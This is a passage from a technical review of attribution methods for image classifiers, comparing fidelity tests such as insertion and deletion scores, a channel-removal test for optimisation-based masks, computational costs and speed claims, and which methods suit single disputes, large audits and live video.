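Zhang and McMillan then tested whether the partial images led to the predicted class through the same internal features as the full photograph. A convolutional network's last feature block has hundreds or thousands of channels, each responding to a different pattern. The test works as follows:

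1. Show the network the full photograph, and find the channel whose removal lowers the predicted class's probability most.
2. Remove that channel by setting it to zero, then look for the next one. Stop when the probability has fallen to half its original value or less.
3. Repeat the insertion test with all these channels removed.
4. Divide the new insertion score by the original one to get the ratio ρ.

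A low ρ means that the map's insertion score depends on the channels that supported the original prediction. A high ρ means that the classifier assigns the partial images to the same class through different channels, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting. The table includes FG-VCE, the existing method with the highest insertion scores, and two versions of EQO with a filter against rerouting. Each cell gives insertion, deletion and ρ, in that order.

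| Method | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.210 / 0.076 / 0.339 | 0.257 / 0.125 / 0.350 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 / 0.039 / 0.357 | 0.154 / 0.065 / 0.335 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 / 0.102 / 0.388 | 0.563 / 0.139 / 0.433 |
| FG-VCE | 0.487 / 0.114 / 0.418 | 0.566 / 0.149 / 0.457 |
| EQO | 0.729 / 0.185 / 0.793 | 0.849 / 0.207 / 0.822 |
| EQO, strict filter | 0.512 / 0.117 / 0.360 | 0.590 / 0.121 / 0.422 |
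| EQO, looser filter | 0.566 / 0.081 / 0.423 | 0.626 / 0.093 / 0.458 |

Removing the channels that mattered most for the original prediction left EQO with about 80% of its insertion score, and the existing methods with between a third and a half of theirs. Removing the same number of random channels from VGG16 left every method with about 99% of its score, so the larger drops depended on which channels were removed. On VGG16, EQO also had by far the highest ρ at three layers and with three stopping points.

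Subtracting deletion scores from insertion scores, as earlier sections do, wouldn't have revealed the problem. EQO has the largest difference, 0.544 on VGG16 and 0.642 on ResNet50, even though its deletion scores are the worst in the table.

In another test, Zhang and McMillan replaced the photograph with an all-black image and ran EQO once for each of the other 999 classes. The image contained no object, so any evidence for a class had to come from the pattern of the mask. The mask in effect acted as an adversarial attack, making VGG16 predict the requested class in 94.7% of runs and ResNet50 in 97.1%.

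Researchers already knew of this risk. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, a 2019 paper on an earlier mask method, describes restrictions added to avoid adversarial masks. Zhang and McMillan add evidence that such masks can get very high insertion scores.

Zhang and McMillan also compared the network's internal activations on partial images with those on the full photograph. In VGG16's last feature block, the mean squared difference was 3.6 for EQO and at most 1.2 for the existing methods. They say that EQO's activations also have a lower cosine similarity to those on the full photograph. But Integrated Gradients has an even lower similarity on both networks (0.260 against EQO's 0.344 on VGG16).

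Their filter, ClipGrad, works during back-propagation. The strict version cancels any part of an update that would push an internal activation further from its value on the full photograph. The looser version only stops the search from raising units that were inactive on the full photograph. Both versions bring ρ down to the usual range and cut the success rate on black images to about 0.1% on VGG16 and ResNet50. Both also have higher insertion scores than all eleven existing methods, so a map can score well on insertion without severe rerouting.

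Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that the channel test has limits. Every partial image changes the network's internal activity to some extent, and no value of ρ marks the point where a map stops being faithful. Setting a channel to zero can itself put the network in an unnatural state. On DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, they removed image patches instead of channels. EQO's ratio was 0.453, slightly below those of two existing methods (0.467 and 0.462), so only the other tests revealed the problem with EQO.

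Zhang and McMillan didn't test any of the attack-based methods covered here. AGI, MFABA, AttEXplore and LA don't use the insertion score to make their maps, so they have less opportunity than EQO to exploit it. FAMPE's selector uses it, but only to choose among eleven settings, while EQO takes 500 optimisation steps for each image. Running the channel test on these methods would show whether their higher insertion scores come with more rerouting.

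### The case for insertion scores

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) defends fidelity tests as the most solid and general way to compare attribution methods. It concedes that nobody can fully eliminate the bias caused by missing pixels, but argues that a wider variety of test cases should even it out. This works if the bias favours different methods in different cases. If every case favours compact maps, adding more cases will make the ranking look more certain without correcting it.

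The paper also combines the rankings from many tests into one leaderboard. Unlike raw scores, rankings don't depend on the network's confidence or on how the formula scales the score. But using rankings doesn't remove the channel-ranking error, because that error changes which method comes first.

The argument that insertion is less vulnerable than deletion to adversarial effects also has some merit. Ruining a prediction is easier than building one up from a blank image, and EQO needed a deliberate search to build one up without real evidence. Zhang and McMillan still use insertion. They consider control over the output necessary but not sufficient for a faithful map, and recommend reporting insertion together with a check such as ρ or the black-image test.

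Large differences also persist when the scoring changes. AGI has a higher insertion score than Integrated Gradients in every paper in the first table, and with both rankings and both image samples. AttEXplore and AGI score much closer together, and their order doesn't stay the same across these changes. Insertion scores can therefore support a claim that AGI beats Integrated Gradients on this test, but not a claim based on a lead of a few hundredths under one set of choices.

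### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Zhang and McMillan recomputed all the maps in their comparison tables under a common set of test conditions. Comparing attack-based methods fairly would require fixing the following:

- the images, including whether the sample leaves out misclassified ones
- the network's weights, the image resolution and the preprocessing
- the class to explain, which can be the predicted class or the labelled one
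- the output to score, such as the probability or the logit, and whether to divide it by the full image's output
- the starting image for insertion and the fill for deletion
- whether the test ranks colour values or whole pixels, and whether maps keep their signs
- the number of pixels per step and the formula for the area
- any smoothing or clipping of the maps before scoring

Each method needs its own attack settings. Researchers should choose these settings on images that aren't used to measure fidelity, and publish them along with the number of gradient evaluations. Comparing each method's score with those of a random ranking and a plain saliency map would show how much the attack improves fidelity.

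Changing the removal procedure might reduce the problem of unnatural images. Zhang and McMillan mention filling in missing pixels with estimates, or making small adversarial changes to pixels instead of erasing them. The second option could favour attack-based methods, which build their maps from the same kind of changes. A comparison that used it would also need at least one other kind of test.

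## What each method costs on a common scale

Readers can compare the number of gradient evaluations between papers because it follows from each algorithm and its settings, not from the test images, the scoring code or the graphics card. They can't compare insertion scores across papers.

The time to produce one map also depends on how many evaluations must run one after another. Attack steps must run in order, but Integrated Gradients fixes all its points in advance, so a GPU with enough memory can process them in a single round. The table gives the computation needed for one ImageNet map at published settings, and the minimum number of rounds when all possible work runs in parallel.

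| Method | Gradient evaluations | Rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20–300 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, 20 copies | 20 | 1 |
| NeFLAG, 1 point | about 3 | about 3 |
| NeFLAG, 20 points | about 60 | at most 21 |
| MFABA | 4–11, at most 51 | 4–11, at most 51 |
| AttEXplore | 200 | 10 |
| AttEXplore++ with MIG, if it takes 10 steps | 200 | 10 |
| FAMPE, fixed α | 200 | 10 |
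| FAMPE, α chosen per image | 310 | 12, plus scoring |
| Local Attribution (LA) | 420–820 | 20 |
| AGI | up to 800 | 20 |
| BIG | up to 1,020 | 101 |
| IG² | about 10,000 | 500 |

LA has a range because its formula and pseudocode differ, and on MaxViT-T it needs 30 rounds instead of 20. AGI's gradients share forward passes, so it does about a quarter less work than 800 separate evaluations, assuming forward and backward passes take equally long. Zhu and colleagues report in their MFABA paper that BIG takes at least 30 to 200 rounds. That fits the integration along the line, but the boundary search takes up to 1,000 more evaluations.

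The two columns rank the methods differently. AttEXplore does far more work than MFABA, but it may need no more rounds.

### Parallel attacks and large batches

AGI's 20 attacks start from the same photograph and don't depend on one another, so a graphics card can run them in parallel, in 20 rounds of 20 images instead of 400 rounds of one. Pan and colleagues expected this to bring the time per map below one second.

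The total is still 800 gradient evaluations, however, and memory use goes up. Back-propagation uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, and the card has to hold them for 20 images at once. Parallel attacks save time only if a single image leaves part of the card idle. If other photographs already keep the card busy, running one photograph's attacks in parallel just delays the others.

An example shows how this affects published speeds. Suppose a graphics card takes 10 milliseconds to process any batch of 1 to 32 gradient evaluations. Method A follows one attack for 10 steps, and method B takes 10 steps with 20 altered copies at each.

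| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient evaluations per image | 10 | 200 |
| Seconds for one image | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Images per second, one at a time | 10 | 10 |
| Images per second, full batches | 320 | 16 |

Both methods take the same time to produce a map for a single image, because that time depends on the number of rounds. With full batches, speed depends on total computation, and method A is 20 times as fast.

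Zhu and colleagues describe both kinds of test for MFABA, but their speed table gives only the largest-batch results. Those results are useful to someone with thousands of photographs, but for a single photograph Integrated Gradients could be faster than MFABA, because it can process 20 points in one round while MFABA has to take its steps in order. The largest batch also depends on how well each program manages memory, so an implementation that wastes memory can make a good method look slow.

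### AGI on four graphics cards

Four papers report AGI's speed on ImageNet. The last column assumes the maximum of 800 gradient evaluations per image.

| Graphics card | Network | Images per second | Evaluations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 | InceptionV3 | 0.07 | 53 |
| RTX 3090 | ResNet-50 | 0.28 | 228 |
| RTX 6000 Ada | not stated | 0.88 | 705 |
| RTX 4090 | VGG16 | 0.93 | 746 |

AGI's speed varies fourteenfold, and the card is only part of the reason. In the RTX 3090 test, Zhu and colleagues allowed 50 steps per attack instead of 20. If they kept the 20 wrong classes, AGI could have needed up to 2,000 evaluations per image, which would put the card's rate at 569 evaluations per second instead of 228. On the same card, AGI processed only 0.21 images per second with another network, EfficientNet.

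### AttEXplore's 47 images per second

The AttEXplore paper reports the highest throughput of any attack-based method on an ImageNet-sized workload, except for MFABA's largest-batch result. Zhu and colleagues ran six methods on an RTX 6000 Ada card. The table also lists the rate implied by each method's usual number of gradient evaluations.

| Method | Images per second | Evaluations per image | Evaluations per second |
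|---|---|---|---|
| AttEXplore | 47.3 | 200 | 9,456 |
| Integrated Gradients | 19.7 | 20–300 | 395–5,924 |
| SmoothGrad | 19.5 | not stated | – |
| BIG | 3.4 | up to 1,020 | up to 3,447 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 2.3 | not stated | – |
| AGI | 0.9 | up to 800 | up to 705 |

AttEXplore's implied rate is more than 13 times AGI's on the same card. Integrated Gradients would need about 480 points per image to match that rate, well above the usual maximum of 300.

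Yavari and colleagues' own version of AttEXplore took 0.292 seconds per image on an RTX 4090, or 3.4 images per second, at 685 gradient evaluations per second. AGI ran at 746 evaluations per second in the same test. AttEXplore therefore processed images 3.7 times as fast as AGI, close to the factor of 4 expected from the two methods' evaluation counts, whereas it was 54 times as fast in the original test. The hardware can't explain the difference between the tests, because AGI ran at almost the same speed on both cards.

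A rough calculation also suggests that 9,456 evaluations per second is too high. ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion multiply-adds for a forward pass and at least as many for a backward pass. At that rate, the card would need to perform about 155 trillion multiplications and additions per second, but its advertised peak is about 91 trillion in standard 32-bit arithmetic. Lower precision would raise the limit, but InceptionV3 and VGG16 both need more operations than ResNet-50.

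The timing run may have used fewer than 20 copies per step. At Yavari and colleagues' rate, 47 images per second allows only 14 or 15 evaluations per image, close to the 10 that AttEXplore needs with one copy per step. Zhu and colleagues don't give the network or batch size for the speed test. In the instructions published with the code, Zhu, Chen and colleagues describe scripts for making maps and scoring them, but none for timing. They also note that users can change the settings to match the paper, which suggests that the defaults are different. Until someone repeats the test with known settings, 3.4 images per second is the safer figure for planning.

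### Grad-CAM and its relatives

Grad-CAM needs no attack and no path. It runs the network once, then propagates the gradient of the class's logit y back to a late layer instead of all the way to the pixels. Each channel k of that layer produces a small grid of values Aᵏ. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight αₖ, then adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

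Grad-CAM = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ )

For DenseNet, a convolutional network, the grid has 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image gives a blurry map.

In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, Grad-CAM had better insertion scores than AGI on InceptionV3 and VGG16, but a worse one on ResNet-50 and worse deletion scores on all three networks. Grad-CAM used one backward pass, while AGI used up to 800. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score puts Grad-CAM ahead only on VGG16, by 0.006. Zhu and colleagues still left Grad-CAM out of their speed test because of its lower accuracy, but included AGI.

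*DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) reports times for Grad-CAM and its variants on an RTX A6000 card, averaged over 100 runs. Grad-CAM took 52 milliseconds per map, and most variants took 49 to 57. Score-CAM, which replaces the gradient with many forward passes, took 1,160 milliseconds.

Their own variant replaces the logit of the predicted class with its lead over the other classes:

Δ = y − β

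Here β can be the average logit of the other classes, the highest of those logits, or a smooth compromise between the two. Using the highest logit contrasts the predicted class with its closest rival. A single AGI attack has a similar aim, but this version takes one backward pass and about 49 milliseconds. Piland and colleagues don't report insertion or deletion scores, so we don't know whether the contrast improves fidelity. They designed the variant to resist "passive fooling", in which someone trains a network so that it stays accurate but its Grad-CAM maps highlight the edges of the picture.

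### A network trained to rank pixels

Another way to save computation is to train a second network to produce the maps. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, trained such an explainer, called AHA, to optimise insertion and deletion scores directly. Training needs gradients, but a ranking doesn't provide useful ones, because a small change in a map usually leaves the order as it was. AHA therefore uses a soft ranking during training:

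1. Make a map, divide it into a grid of regions and average the values in each.
2. Compare each region's average aᵢ with each rank's target value pⱼ, using the similarity −(aᵢ − pⱼ)².
3. Convert the similarities into shares, so that each region's shares add up to 1 and so do each rank's.
4. Use the shares to remove or insert regions partially, at 16 stages, and run the classifier on the results.
5. Adjust the explainer to lower the deletion score and raise the insertion score.

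For example, suppose two regions have averages of 0.9 and 0.6, and the target values are 1 for first place and 0.5 for second. With a smoothing setting of 0.1 and no added noise, the first region gets 82% of first place. If the averages were 0.76 and 0.74, it would get only 52%. The shares change smoothly with the map, so the explainer can learn from them.

Training took about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards. The table gives results for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, averaged over three ways of filling in missing pixels. Times were measured on an RTX 4090.

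| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.498 | 0.286 | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.554 | 0.186 | 0.251 |
| LeGrad | 0.567 | 0.167 | 0.006 |
| TIS | 0.638 | 0.142 | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.611 | 0.156 | 13.645 |
| AHA | 0.611 | 0.138 | 0.016 |
| AHA, 3 refinement steps | 0.649 | 0.121 | 0.547 |

LeGrad uses gradients inside the transformer, TIS tests the network on subsets of image patches, and MDA searches for the best patch order for each image. AHA matches MDA's insertion score and runs about 850 times as fast. The optional refinement steps briefly train the explainer on the image being explained, which improves both scores but takes 34 times as long. Schinagl and colleagues didn't test any attack-based methods.

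On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, Grad-CAM had a better insertion score than AHA (0.627 against 0.591) in about the same time, but AHA had a much better deletion score (0.174 against 0.275). HiResCAM, a close relative of Grad-CAM, had the same scores as Grad-CAM but took 19 milliseconds instead of 4. When a map needs only one backward pass, the software can evidently affect running time as much as the method does.

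AHA's good scores are partly circular because it was trained on the same measures. It also did well on ROAD, a removal test that fills gaps with noisy estimates of the missing pixels. AHA scored 0.555, compared with 0.543 for TIS and 0.498 for MDA. But ROAD still measures the effect of removing pixels, so it isn't fully independent of the measures used in training.

More seriously, AHA doesn't run the classifier when it makes a map without refinement. To test the effect of changing the classifier, Schinagl and colleagues fine-tuned one on photographs with a white circle added to every image of sunglasses. Its accuracy on sunglasses with circles rose to 100%. In their published example, the explainer, which was trained on the original classifier, still highlighted the usual features of sunglasses and highlighted the circle only as they added refinement steps. A saliency map would have used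 the new classifier's gradients from the start.

Schinagl and colleagues calculate that training saves time overall after about 1,200 maps compared with MDA and 14,000 compared with TIS. These figures measure elapsed time, but training occupies four cards and the other methods occupy one. In card-hours, the break-even points are about four times as high.

### Choosing a method for three jobs

When someone disputes the classification of a single image, even the slowest methods are fast enough to use. At the RTX 4090's rate of 746 evaluations per second, AGI could attack toward all 999 wrong classes in about 54 seconds, so it needn't draw 20 at random. If the dispute is about one alternative, such as "polecat" instead of "koala", a single attack toward that class takes at most 40 evaluations. Running AttEXplore 20 times with different random draws would take about 6 seconds and show which parts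 of its map are stable.

The remaining time is better used to test the maps than to make more of them. One direct test is to cover the highlighted region and check whether the prediction changes, like removing the black dog from the Labrador photograph. Passive fooling is a reason not to rely on Grad-CAM alone if the network's owner has an interest in the outcome.

In a million-image audit, total computation matters, and parallel attacks don't reduce it. The table assumes 700 gradient evaluations per second on one card, roughly the rate in Yavari and colleagues' test.

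| Method | Evaluations per image | Hours for a million images |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 1 | 0.4 |
| AttEXplore, 1 copy per step | 10 | 4 |
| NeFLAG, 10 points | about 30 | 12 |
| AttEXplore, 20 copies per step | 200 | 79 |
| LA | 420–820 | 167–325 |
| AGI | up to 800 | 317 |
| IG² | about 10,000 | 3,968 |

AttEXplore with one copy per step is a sensible first choice, because using 20 copies would take 75 more hours and barely improve its insertion score. MFABA would take 2 to 4 hours, but it is unclear how much it improves on a saliency map. In Zhu and colleagues' original test, its insertion scores were about two to three times the saliency map's, but in their 2024 test the two methods scored almost the same on three of four networks. The auditors could then run AGI on the 1,000 most suspicious images in about 20 minutes.

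AHA would need 18 card-hours for training and about 4.4 hours for the maps. This is competitive for a vision transformer, especially if the auditors expect to explain several million images with the same classifier. But the explainer can miss shortcuts like the white circle, which audits often look for, if the classifier has changed since the explainer's training. Auditors who can replace the classifier could also consider robust training, which makes plain gradients clearer.

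A live video stream at 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame, including the classifier's own work. AttEXplore took about 29 milliseconds for one of its 10 steps on the RTX 4090. MFABA's published speed of 52 images per second comes from large batches, and collecting 32 frames to fill a batch would delay the video by about a second. Its number of steps also varies, so a frame that is hard to attack could delay the frames after it.

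Grad-CAM is the simplest choice for a convolutional network if a coarse map is enough. It took 4 milliseconds on ConvNeXt with an RTX 4090, but the 52 milliseconds that Piland and colleagues measured on an RTX A6000 would be too slow for every frame. For a vision transformer, LeGrad and AHA are fast enough, at 6 and 16 milliseconds. A saliency map is also quick to compute, but it would probably flicker, since the gradient in Samek and colleagues' weightlifting video changed much faster than the class score. If the viewer needs finer detail, AttEXplore could explain about three frames per second on a dedicated GPU.
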